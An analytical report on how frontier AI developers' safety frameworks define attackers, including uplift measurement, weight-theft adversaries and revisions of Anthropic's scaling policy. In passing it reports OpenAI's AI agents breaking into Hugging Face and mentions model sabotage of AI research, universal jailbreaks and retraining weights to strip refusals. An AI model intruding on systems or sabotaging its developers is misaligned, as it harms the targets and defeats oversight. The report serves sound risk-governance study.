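# Standardised and developer-specified adversary definitions in frontier AI safety frameworks

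## What an adversary definition is and when two safety claims can be compared

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it tests its most capable models for severe risks, what protections it adds when a test raises concern, and when it will hold a model back. Companies began to publish these policies in 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research nonprofit, compares twelve, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most cover the risk that a model could help people seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with cyberattacks, or act with a high degree of autonomy.

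Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protection once a model reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices to make and use a CBRN weapon, the developer tightens security, controls how people can use the model and monitors that use in real time. In some frameworks, a threshold can also stop a release or stop development. In 2025, several developers applied stronger protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, "Critical" under its framework. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity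 rating*, the company released it only to a small group of vetted customers.

A threat actor (also called an adversary or attacker) is the person, group, state or AI system that a developer assumes will misuse a model, defeat its safeguards or steal it. An adversary definition specifies how skilled and knowledgeable the actor is, how many people are involved, and how much money, time and access they have. In the CBRN commitment above, replacing "novices" with "trained chemists" may put the same model on the other side of the threshold.

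### Three roles for the attacker

Attackers appear in safety frameworks in three roles, and developers test and protect against each in a different way.

One type of adversary is a user who wants instructions, code or troubleshooting from the model. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much the model raises an actor's chance of success over a stated baseline without it. In a typical uplift study, researchers give one group of people the model and another group only a web search, set both the same task, and compare how they do.

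Another attacker looks for wordings or tricks that get past a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters around it. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore separates safeguard evaluations, run with these protections in place, from tests of the most a model can do before the developer adds them.

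Another adversary steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, beyond the developer's filters and monitoring. The relevant question is how capable an attacker the developer's security can keep out, and the research organisation RAND has graded such attackers in five levels.

One person may fill all of these roles, but a developer cannot assume this. Google DeepMind expects that the low to medium resourced actors who would gain most from help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to pose much of a threat to its weights, according to a passage from its framework quoted in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). Theft no longer matters if a developer offers the weights for download. As Zhang points out, users can then retrain the model to remove its refusals,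 and the developer cannot recall it.

### What a complete claim contains

If a developer reports that its new model gives "no meaningful uplift" to people who want to build a biological weapon, the claim is incomplete until the developer also states the actor, the task, the actor's resources and access, the baseline, and the measure of success.

Organisations use even the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND researchers use it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for the help AI gives bad actors with harmful tasks. Anthropic uses it for CBRN risks without defining a method, and OpenAI has on rare occasions used it for changes between successive versions of a model.

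*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, gives a similar list of what an uplift study must fix in advance, then reports a study based on it. The study is a good illustration of how much each item affects the result.

Amazon's framework describes the actor as a "non-subject matter expert". To recruit such people, Gupta and colleagues had to set a minimum and maximum level of education, and these differed between the study's chemical and nuclear scenarios. For the chemical scenarios, participants must have passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but must not have completed a major or minor in it. For the nuclear scenarios, there was no minimum, and participants could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science.

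Participants wrote plans for attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, covering steps such as getting materials, production and deployment, but built nothing. The study therefore measured planning, and someone who can write a good plan may still fail at the lab work.

**Resources and access.** *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that different threat models imply very different access to equipment, so researchers who worry about a lone, unsophisticated attacker should not give their participants expensive software. Resources also include access to the model, since an attacker who can retrain the weights has more options than one who types into a public website.

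Safety claims can also differ in the baseline they use to measure uplift. The control group in the Amazon study had an ordinary search engine. OpenAI's framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon's compares it with whatever research and tools are public now. The difference between these baselines will grow as public tools improve, so a model may give large uplift over the tools of 2021 and almost none over last month's. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) deals with this by estimating the risk from attackers with little or no AI before it estimates what AI adds. Gupta and colleagues also used a second baseline. One group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on another day, and the researchers compared the two versions. No group revised a plan without the model, so this comparison cannot separate the model's help from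 the benefit of a second day's work.

The result of a safety evaluation can depend on how success is measured. Specialists graded the plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. The model reached expert level in all four CBRN domains when the criterion was whether its instructions matched those of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift over public tools only in the radiological domain. A developer could truthfully lead with either result, and readers would get quite different impressions of the same model.

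### When claims can be ranked

If all of these parts match, a reader can compare two results and, allowing for sampling error, say which model gives more uplift or which protection holds better. In practice, the parts rarely all match. Gupta and colleagues find that existing CBRN evaluations differ in how they define non-experts, in the threats they cover, and in their baselines, scoring and decision rules.

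Some safety claims can be ranked even when their adversary definitions don't fully match. Suppose one laboratory's filters held for a month against ten professional hackers, and another's held for a day against two amateurs seeking the same kind of answer. The professionals could try anything the amateurs could, so the first laboratory has shown everything the second has, and more. The second laboratory's filters are not necessarily worse, because professionals have not tested them. The ranking requires one attacker to be at least as strong as the other in every respect. If one team had a month and no money, and the other had a day and a million dollars, neither result implies the other. The same reasoning applies to claims about theft of model weights.

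The uplift a model gives one actor can't be inferred from the uplift it gives a more or less skilled actor, because uplift is the difference between an actor's chance of success with the model and without it. A more skilled actor is more likely to succeed in both cases. An expert may gain little from advice she already knows, or a great deal because she can act on advice that a novice would fail to carry out.

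Here is an invented example. One model changes the chance that an attack succeeds as follows:

| Actor | Without the model | With the model | Added percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 2% | 1 | 2.0 |
| Expert team | 20% | 45% | 25 | 2.25 |

Laboratories A and B test the same model and report their results honestly. Laboratory A studies only novices and reports no meaningful uplift, while Laboratory B studies only expert teams and reports that the model more than doubles their chance of success. A reader who sees these results without being told who was studied will conclude that the laboratories tested two different models, one safe and one dangerous.

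Laboratory A may well have failed to detect its rise from 1% to 2%. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, a trial needs roughly 2,300 novices in each group to detect a rise that small, but only about 50 expert teams in each group to detect the rise from 20% to 45%. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND trial of biological attack planning in which 15 teams used either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were, but with so few teams it could easily have missed a substantial one.

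The choice of measure also matters. The experts gain 25 times as much as the novices in percentage points, but the two gains are nearly equal as ratios. If Laboratory A had reported ratios, it would have had to say that the model doubles a novice's chances.

It is tempting to say that Laboratory B has found the real danger. That depends on how many attackers of each kind there are. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as

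$$E[H] = N \times P \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ the harm that a success does. Suppose that $h$ is the same for both actors and that the model does not change how many people try. Then the model adds as much expected harm through novices as through expert teams when novices make 25 attempts for each attempt by an expert team. If they make more than that, the larger danger lies in the row that Laboratory A called safe. Neither laboratory can work this out from its own row.

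Full reporting would not always let readers rank two models either. A second model might raise the novice's chance from 1% to 6% and the expert team's from 20% to 25%. It would then be more dangerous than the first model when novices use it and less dangerous when experts do. To call one model safer overall, a reader needs a view about who is likely to attack.

### Three meanings of "standardise"

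People who call for standard adversary definitions can mean at least three things, and the invented laboratories show how far each would help.

With a common vocabulary, all parties describe attackers in the same terms but choose for themselves which attackers to consider. Laboratory A would still study novices, and Laboratory B would still study experts. A reader could see at once that the two reports cover different attackers, but still could not rank the reports. Zhang favours a common vocabulary, arguing that laboratories can use it without agreeing on their threat models and that it makes their disagreements visible.

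A required adversary goes further, because an outside body names an attacker against whom everyone must show protection. If that attacker is the novice, Laboratory B has to fill in its missing row. The two laboratories may still represent the novice differently. One might recruit biology students for a two-day exercise and the other office workers for an afternoon, and part of any gap between their results would come from the difference in recruits.

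A common test also removes that freedom. Everyone represents the attacker in the same way, with the same rules for recruitment, time, tools and scoring, and the numbers can be compared only under these conditions. Anterola and colleagues propose something close to this for capability thresholds. They use "harmonization" to mean a common minimum and a shared way of measuring, which leaves each company free to set stricter thresholds.

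### The case for each side

One argument for common definitions is that they help readers compare laboratories' safety claims. When laboratories assume different attackers, each is measuring, in Zhang's words, "a delta against a different zero", and outsiders often cannot see the mismatch. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that policymakers cannot pool results from studies that use different definitions and outcome measures. Anterola and colleagues argue that if nobody can compare or audit thresholds, a company can adopt a weak one, claim to meet much the same commitments as its rivals, and so pressure them to do the same. Zhang also cites a precedent in finance, where six agencies rated companies on their environmental and social record without a shared framework. Their ratings correlated at only 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in which attributes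 they assessed accounted for 38% of the divergence.

One argument against a standard adversary definition is that developers' systems differ, and so do the people who can reach them. The Frontier Model Forum advises that tests of a model's maximum capability should assume a specific attacker, such as someone who abuses online access or someone who steals the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it, "rather than assuming an adversary of unlimited resources". A chatbot open to the public, a hacking model for vetted professionals and a model with downloadable weights face different attackers, so a single required definition could be too weak for one of them and irrelevant to another. The concern can also change within one company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against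 misuse at scale after release. A standard may also be premature. Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds because they leave room for different models and contexts while understanding of these risks is at an early stage. Anterola and colleagues, who favour common floors, tried to derive one for biological risk and found too little evidence to support a number.

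## How twelve developers describe their attackers

The governments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 gave little guidance on attackers to the sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks there. The ministers' statement lists factors that may count in judging a model's risk, such as its capabilities, safeguards, foreseeable misuse and the setting in which people use it, but the list omits an attacker's skill and resources. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, nobody has published a set of thresholds that everyone accepts.

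Jackson and colleagues found that Mistral, Zhipu AI and four other firms had promised a safety framework but not yet published one, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither promised nor published one. Several of these companies offer their models' weights for download. Zhang points out that such developers are the most exposed to attackers after release and have published the least about those attackers.

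### The wordings side by side

Twelve developers had published a framework by 21 April 2026. Besides the large American companies, they include Cohere of Canada, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, NAVER of South Korea and Magic, an American start-up. Zhang, in a master's project at Tsinghua University, copied out the phrases they use to describe people who might misuse a model for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. The table shortens the main phrases. The OpenAI entries follow the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). "None" means the developer describes no attacker there, though it may discuss the risk.

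| Developer | Date of framework | Biological and chemical misuse | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Feb 2025 | "a non-subject matter expert" | Moderately skilled, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations |
| Anthropic | Apr 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; expert-backed teams for novel weapons | None |
| Cohere | Feb 2025 | None | None |
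| G42 | Feb 2025 | Individual with only introductory biology experience | "a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind | Sep 2025 | Low to medium resourced actors | Well-resourced state actors |
| Magic | Jul 2024 | A malicious non-expert or an expert | A malicious expert; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Apr 2026 | Small cells of low or moderate skill; a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors | Human expert teams, as a yardstick for the model |
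| Microsoft | Feb 2025 | Medium-skilled (such as a STEM education); expert (a doctorate in a related field) | Low-skilled; low- to medium-skilled; well-resourced and expert |
| NAVER | Aug 2024 | None | None |
| Nvidia | Feb 2025 | None | None |
| OpenAI | Apr 2025 | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background; expert | None in the thresholds |
| xAI | Dec 2025 | No skill or resources given | None |

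Different developers can give the same person different labels. OpenAI counts anyone with "a basic relevant technical background" as a novice, while Microsoft's example of medium skill is a STEM education (science, technology, engineering or mathematics). A biology graduate could therefore be a novice to OpenAI and a medium-skilled actor to Microsoft, and may or may not be one of Meta's "moderate skill" actors. Zhang objects that developers use labels such as "low skilled" and "well-resourced" without explaining them, and asks what makes someone an expert. Microsoft uses levels of education to explain its skill grades for biology and chemistry, but gives no such examples for cyberattackers.

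Magic gives by far the fullest description. Its threshold for cyberattacks covers a model with which a talented computer science undergraduate, given three months and $1 million of computing, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. This is specific enough for a critic to argue that the sum should be $10,000 or that the student should have a year, which would be impossible with "a well-resourced actor". However, Magic doesn't state the student's chance of success without the model. Its threshold for a malicious expert does include a baseline. The model must cut the cost of breaking infrastructure, or of finding new zero-days (security flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about), to a tenth of what the expert would otherwise have spent.

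### Thresholds without a user

Zhang took phrases from anywhere in a document, which can make a threshold look more specific than it is. Zhang's entry for OpenAI under cyberattacks includes "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers", but neither phrase is part of a threshold. OpenAI uses the first when it describes the harm that a very capable model could cause, and the second in an appendix on safeguards. OpenAI does not specify an attacker in its High threshold, which a model reaches if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets.

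Most other developers leave the user out too. Jackson and colleagues reproduce the cyber thresholds of eight developers, and only Amazon, Microsoft and Magic specify who would be using the model. Meta's threshold mentions human expert teams, but only to indicate how hard the automated task must be. The model has to find flaws that would take such a team a month or more. Meta's 2025 framework also required it to do this for much less than the black-market price of similar services. The April 2026 version, as Zhang quotes it, has "significantly less cost and/or time" instead. Presumably this means less than the expert team would need, which is harder to check than a market price.

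Jackson and colleagues ask whether a model that can automate attacks on hardened targets is supposed to do so for a novice or an expert. They warn that developers may underestimate the risk if their tests do not account for an expert attacker.

Leaving the user out is defensible at OpenAI's higher, Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. The user's skill hardly matters with such a model, although money and access still do. Leaving the user out is harder to defend at the High level, because amateurs usually lack skill, while a criminal gang may have skilled people but too few of them, and a model could solve one of these problems without solving the other.

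A threshold about novices can be less cautious than one about experts, even though it may sound more cautious. A model has to supply more skill to help a novice do a task than to help an expert do the same task, so the developer would reach the expert threshold sooner. An expert who could already do the task without the model would not count, however, because most thresholds concern what the model adds.

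### OpenAI's later documents

OpenAI has since published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, and it continues to use the *Preparedness Framework*. Both documents define a novice identically, but their cyber wording differs. In the newer document, the tier that corresponds to High covers "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" through the removal of the same bottlenecks. OpenAI evidently means a group rather than a lone amateur or a large state agency, but the wording doesn't make clear how large a "small" organization can be.

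The newer document's biology tiers can also overlap. Tier 1, the lowest, covers models with little advantage over public information or search engines. Tier 2 covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. A model that gives a novice far more help than the 2021 tools did, but little more than a good search engine does today, would fit both tiers.

The tiers also don't clearly cover a model that gives experts a great deal of help with a known weapon. Tier 1, the lowest, includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts", and Tier 3 includes one that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. The model that raised the invented expert team's chance of success from 20% to 45% in the previous section might fall between these descriptions. Read literally, "lowers barriers to experts" would put it in Tier 1.

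OpenAI also defines harm at two scales. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework's definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Two OpenAI claims about "severe harm" may therefore refer to harms that differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more.

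In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI responded in August with *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it said it would "evolve" its *Preparedness Framework*. The changes it described concern monitoring, alignment and containment, and do not include a new definition of a human attacker. In November, OpenAI added that it now uses safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

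Meanwhile, OpenAI kept applying its 2025 thresholds. In August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released, and on 1 September it confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian news report from November, gives a definition of Critical that closely matches the 2025 wording, so OpenAI had apparently not replaced that definition by then.

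OpenAI's threshold does not specify a user, but the company protects GPT-6 Cyber largely by choosing who can use it. CNA reports that the vetted customers belong to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised security work such as penetration testing, in which experts attack a system with its owner's permission. To judge whether this protection is enough, an outsider would want to know who OpenAI thinks might get in, because a criminal using a false company name would call for quite different checks from a state agency that takes over a real customer's account.

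### Two pairs of similar thresholds

OpenAI's High threshold in biology looks much like Meta's concern with small cells of low or moderate skill. Both developers worry that non-experts might cause a catastrophe with a model's help. Whether a reader can tell which developer is more cautious depends on the other parts of the claim.

OpenAI specifies the attacker's background but not the number of people. Meta gives a rough number but does not define its skill levels. If "moderate skill" includes OpenAI's novice, Meta's cell could do whatever the novice could do alone. The cell would then need less help from a model, so, all else being equal, a model would reach Meta's threshold before OpenAI's.

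OpenAI's and Meta's thresholds also differ in what kind of help counts. OpenAI's covers the creation of "known biological or chemical threats". Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes, identifies scenarios that could lead to them, and assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to carrying out a scenario. Helping someone make a toxin, but not spread it, would count under OpenAI's threshold. It would count under Meta's only if making the toxin is a large enough part of the scenario.

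The baselines may also differ. OpenAI's is the tools of 2021, while Meta's phrase "substantially contribute" includes no comparison. If Meta's staff use today's tools as the baseline, Meta's threshold would be harder to reach in this respect. Zhang quotes Meta as taking account of money, computing, restricted materials and laboratory access, none of which OpenAI mentions in its threshold. Meta may be stricter in one respect and OpenAI in another, so the reader cannot tell which threshold is stricter overall.

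The cyber thresholds of Amazon and Microsoft are a fairer test, because both companies specify a user. Both thresholds are also called "Critical" and concern finding and exploiting security flaws. Microsoft's has two alternatives, and the table uses the one about low-skilled actors.

| Part of the claim | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Moderate, such as an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations | Low, with no example |
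| Number of people | One, in the example | Missing |
| Money and time | Missing | Missing |
| Access to the model | Missing | Missing |
| Task | Discover new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | Identify and exploit major flaws |
| Baseline | Other research and tools open to the public | Missing |
| Measure | "material uplift" that would enable the actor to do the task | "meaningful uplift" to the actor's ability |

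At first sight, Amazon's threshold is more cautious than Microsoft's, because Amazon's attacker already knows something about hacking and a model needs to add less to reach it. A model that lets a student of computer security find new flaws but is useless to someone with no training would meet Amazon's threshold but not Microsoft's.

The order could reverse for a different model. Many organisations are slow to install updates, and much crime relies on flaws that are already public. Suppose a model can guide an untrained person through attacks on such flaws but cannot find new ones. Microsoft's threshold could apply, since the flaws are major and the help is meaningful, but Amazon's would not, because its attacker has to discover new flaws. A reader therefore can't rank the two thresholds, even though they share a name and a subject and both specify a user.

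With a common vocabulary, readers could tell whether Microsoft's "low" is below Amazon's "moderate" and by how much. To resolve the difference in task and fill in the missing rows, the companies would still have to say more, or someone else would have to specify what they must say.

### What independent reviewers found

The most detailed outside assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers then at the nonprofit SaferAI. It scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which come from a proposal for adapting to AI the risk management used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, the passages it was based on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

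Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from not doing things that at least one competitor already does.

Descriptions of attackers fall mostly under what Stelling and colleagues call risk modelling, an account of how a risk turns into harm. Risk modelling is part of risk identification, where the median score was 16% and a company combining the best existing practices would score 47%. The 16% is at best a rough guide to how well companies describe attackers, because risk identification also includes the search for unknown risks, on which most companies scored close to zero. A company can also score well overall without describing attackers clearly. Anthropic ranked first, but Zhang found no description of a cyberattacker in its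 2026 policies.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company with careful private threat models and a short public document would score badly. Scoring also involves judgement.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. The scores are low partly because the companies describe their attackers vaguely, and a company cannot estimate expected harm until it has decided whose attempts to count.

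Jackson and colleagues also criticise the words "meaningful", "material" and "significant", which developers use without definition and can reinterpret as models improve. In an early version of its framework, OpenAI proposed a firmer threshold, treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why.

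They also criticise developers who compare each new model with earlier AI systems. If every model is only slightly more dangerous than the one before, each can pass even as the total danger grows. This objection does not apply to OpenAI's biology threshold, because its baseline is fixed at 2021.

### The developers' case for tailoring

Developers have good reason to want some control over which attackers they consider, because their products reach different people. In its newer framework, OpenAI says it fits its protections to a model's capabilities and to how it releases the model. Meta, in a passage that Zhang quotes, aims to model "competent, incentivized adversaries whose capabilities reflect the specific deployment context". The Frontier Model Forum's advice to assume a specific attacker is based on the same idea.

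Developers also know things that outsiders do not. OpenAI draws on monitoring of its released models, investigations and outside experts. It notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it consults national security officials instead. Zhang concedes that secrecy about evaluations may keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it, though it makes results harder to compare.

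Threats also change quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using AI for 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. A committee that defined a standard attacker in 2024 might have assumed that someone with limited skill could do far less.

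These reasons justify letting a developer choose its own attacker much more than they justify leaving that attacker vague. If Amazon and Meta face different attackers, readers need to know whom each company has in mind, or they will mistake a difference in customers for a difference in safety. A company can also describe an attacker without revealing how it knows about them. For example, Magic's sentence about the student with $1 million discloses no threat intelligence or instructions for causing harm.

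Companies that wanted flexible definitions to keep up with changing threats had mostly not used that flexibility in their published texts, which weakens their argument. When Zhang surveyed the twelve frameworks, eight were more than a year old, and Magic's and NAVER's dated from the summer of 2024. In both of Anthropic's cases, moreover, the change was in what people could do with AI. The attackers were a criminal with little skill and a state-sponsored group, both familiar types, and a definition based on what they had before using the model would still fit them.

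Several developers also say they want their tests to be realistic, which is difficult without a definite attacker. Microsoft says the resources it puts into elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do) should reflect those "available to actors". OpenAI tries to match the high end of what it expects attackers to achieve. Zhang replies that realism is relative to an actor, and gives the number of attempts as an example. Testers often let a model try a task several times and count it as solved if any attempt works. If a model succeeds 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is about 10% with five attempts and about 87% with a hundred. Whether five or a hundred is realistic depends on the attacker's time and money, and most of the twelve developers specify neither.

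A company could define its attacker precisely but choose a weak one, with two weeks and $500, and truthfully report that its model is safe against that attacker. A developer that picks its own attacker therefore also needs to explain why stronger ones do not matter. Vague wording at least lets a cautious company act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI, for example, says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Stelling and colleagues also say that companies should explain their revisions, because outsiders otherwise can't tell whether a company is adjusting to new threats or weakening its commitments.

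OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and says that pausing training in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It asks for shared standards that leave room for different technical approaches. It favours perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, used alongside other evaluations. Two companies that measured perplexity in the same way could compare their models on it and still disagree about which attackers, from a student to a state, they should protect those models against.

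## How Anthropic's definitions of its attackers have changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* first appeared in September 2023 and had gone through nine versions by July 2026. The company keeps the old versions online with a changelog, so readers can compare how it defined its attackers at different dates.

Anthropic organised the early versions around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. ASL-2 was the ordinary level, but a model that reached certain capability thresholds needed ASL-3, which had a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights.

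### Who might steal the weights

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 1.0* (2023) required ASL-3 security to make it unlikely that non-state attackers could steal the weights, and to ensure that states could do so only at "significant expense". Version 2.0, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), describes the standard as protection against "non-state adversaries". In its changelog, Anthropic says it "clarified" which attackers were in scope. But a claim to meet the 2023 standard would have been stronger, because that standard also covered states to some degree.

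Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from March 2025, gives a full list of attackers. Its security standard covered hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days.

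Anthropic excluded these attackers on the grounds that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Which attackers the security standard covered therefore depended on the misuse tests. If a model began to give state weapons programmes real help, Anthropic would lose its reason for excluding those states.

Version 2.1 covered employees with one exception. In a footnote, Anthropic promised to mitigate "most insider risk" but excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, replaced that footnote with a promise to mitigate only "basic" insider risk, and excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic confirmed in the changelog that this was a narrowing. All of its models were still at ASL-2 on that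 date, and it first activated ASL-3 eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4.

The new footnote defines a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. An employee with the right permissions would count as sophisticated even without any training, and a skilled hacker in the marketing department would count as basic. An employee who could request access but hasn't yet done so seems to fit the definitions of both basic and sophisticated insiders.

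Security that meets the March standard also meets the May standard, but not vice versa. Because both are called ASL-3, a reader who knows only that a model has ASL-3 security could assume that it covers attackers it does not.

The size of the change depends on how many employees can request access, and Anthropic's policy gives no figure. Its October 2024 plans for ASL-3 suggest that this group is important. Anthropic intended to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access, granted after an employee gave a reason and obtained approval. Everyone eligible for that process would be a sophisticated insider under the new footnote.

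### Anthropic's reasons for excluding insiders

Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its web page and gave its reasons in the changelog. Its chemical and biological scenario involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request) than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. The other threshold that required ASL-3 security covered models able to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. For those models, Anthropic was mainly worried about sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

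One objection to the first reason is that a single employee who posted the weights online would give an unguarded model to everyone with enough computing power to run it. Anthropic could not recall the weights the way it can repair a jailbreak, so a single theft could do a great deal of harm even if very few employees could steal them. Anthropic could reply that a thief would probably rather sell the weights or use them in secret than publish them. This may well be true, but the changelog does not include that argument.

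The reasons also seem to justify excluding criminal gangs, which the standard still covered. If theft matters little to the chemical and biological scenario, it matters little when a gang is the thief. Anthropic might answer that there are many more gangs than employees with access, but that argument depends on how many there are of each, and Anthropic published neither number.

The timing is suspicious but inconclusive. The two thresholds Anthropic cited had not changed since March, so it could have given the same reasons six weeks earlier. A company about to fail its own standard would have wanted to revise it at this point, but so would a company that was preparing to audit its security and discovered that nobody could say what "most insider risk" meant.

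### Theft in the 2026 versions

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one developer paused to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections but no longer lists the attackers they cover, which makes it harder to tell which thieves Anthropic promises to keep out. For models that could help create novel weapons, the policy recommends that the industry defend against "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors", with security roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels, but it commits Anthropic itself to protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

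Insiders reappear at the highest threshold, which concerns models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends protection against malicious employees with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive. It also plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders. Anthropic says it cannot promise to implement the full recommended protection unilaterally. It has promised to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead over its competitors.

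### Who might build a weapon

The first version of the policy did not specify who might misuse a model. A model reached the ASL-3 misuse threshold if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic expected the danger to come first from non-state attackers, but the threshold was not limited to them.

The 2023 policy did, however, set the attacker's resources indirectly. It counted a model as dangerous if someone could bring out the dangerous ability with further training and prompting that cost less than 1% of the original training. For a model that cost $100 million to train, this implies an attacker with up to $1 million. The implied budget rose with the model's training cost, whether or not real attackers had more to spend. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced the percentage with a requirement to match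 the efforts it expected from potential adversaries. This was more realistic but harder to check, because outsiders could no longer calculate the budget.

Version 2.0 also introduced the attacker definition that Anthropic still uses for known weapons, "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". A model that helped only expert teams would therefore not have crossed any CBRN threshold in that version. To cover this case, Anthropic added a second threshold in March 2025, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and the original threshold became CBRN-3.

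The definition of CBRN-3 in version 2.2 is among the most complete that any developer has published. It specifies an attacker with a basic scientific background, no initial specialised expertise, funding, up to a year, and full access to the model, and compares the result with what the same person could do with the online resources of 2023. It omits only the amount of funding. The main text requires the model to help people make or obtain a weapon "and deploy" it, while the appendix requires only help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. A model that helped with production alone would therefore cross the threshold only under the appendix.

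In the 2026 versions, Anthropic replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with thresholds for non-novel (CB-1) and novel (CB-2) chemical and biological weapons. Neither new threshold covers radiological or nuclear weapons. CB-1 keeps the person with a basic technical background but drops the year, the funding and the 2023 baseline. It also adds a requirement that the weapon have serious potential for catastrophic damage. A judgement about whether a model meets CB-1 therefore doesn't quite carry over to CBRN-3, even though the attacker sounds the same.

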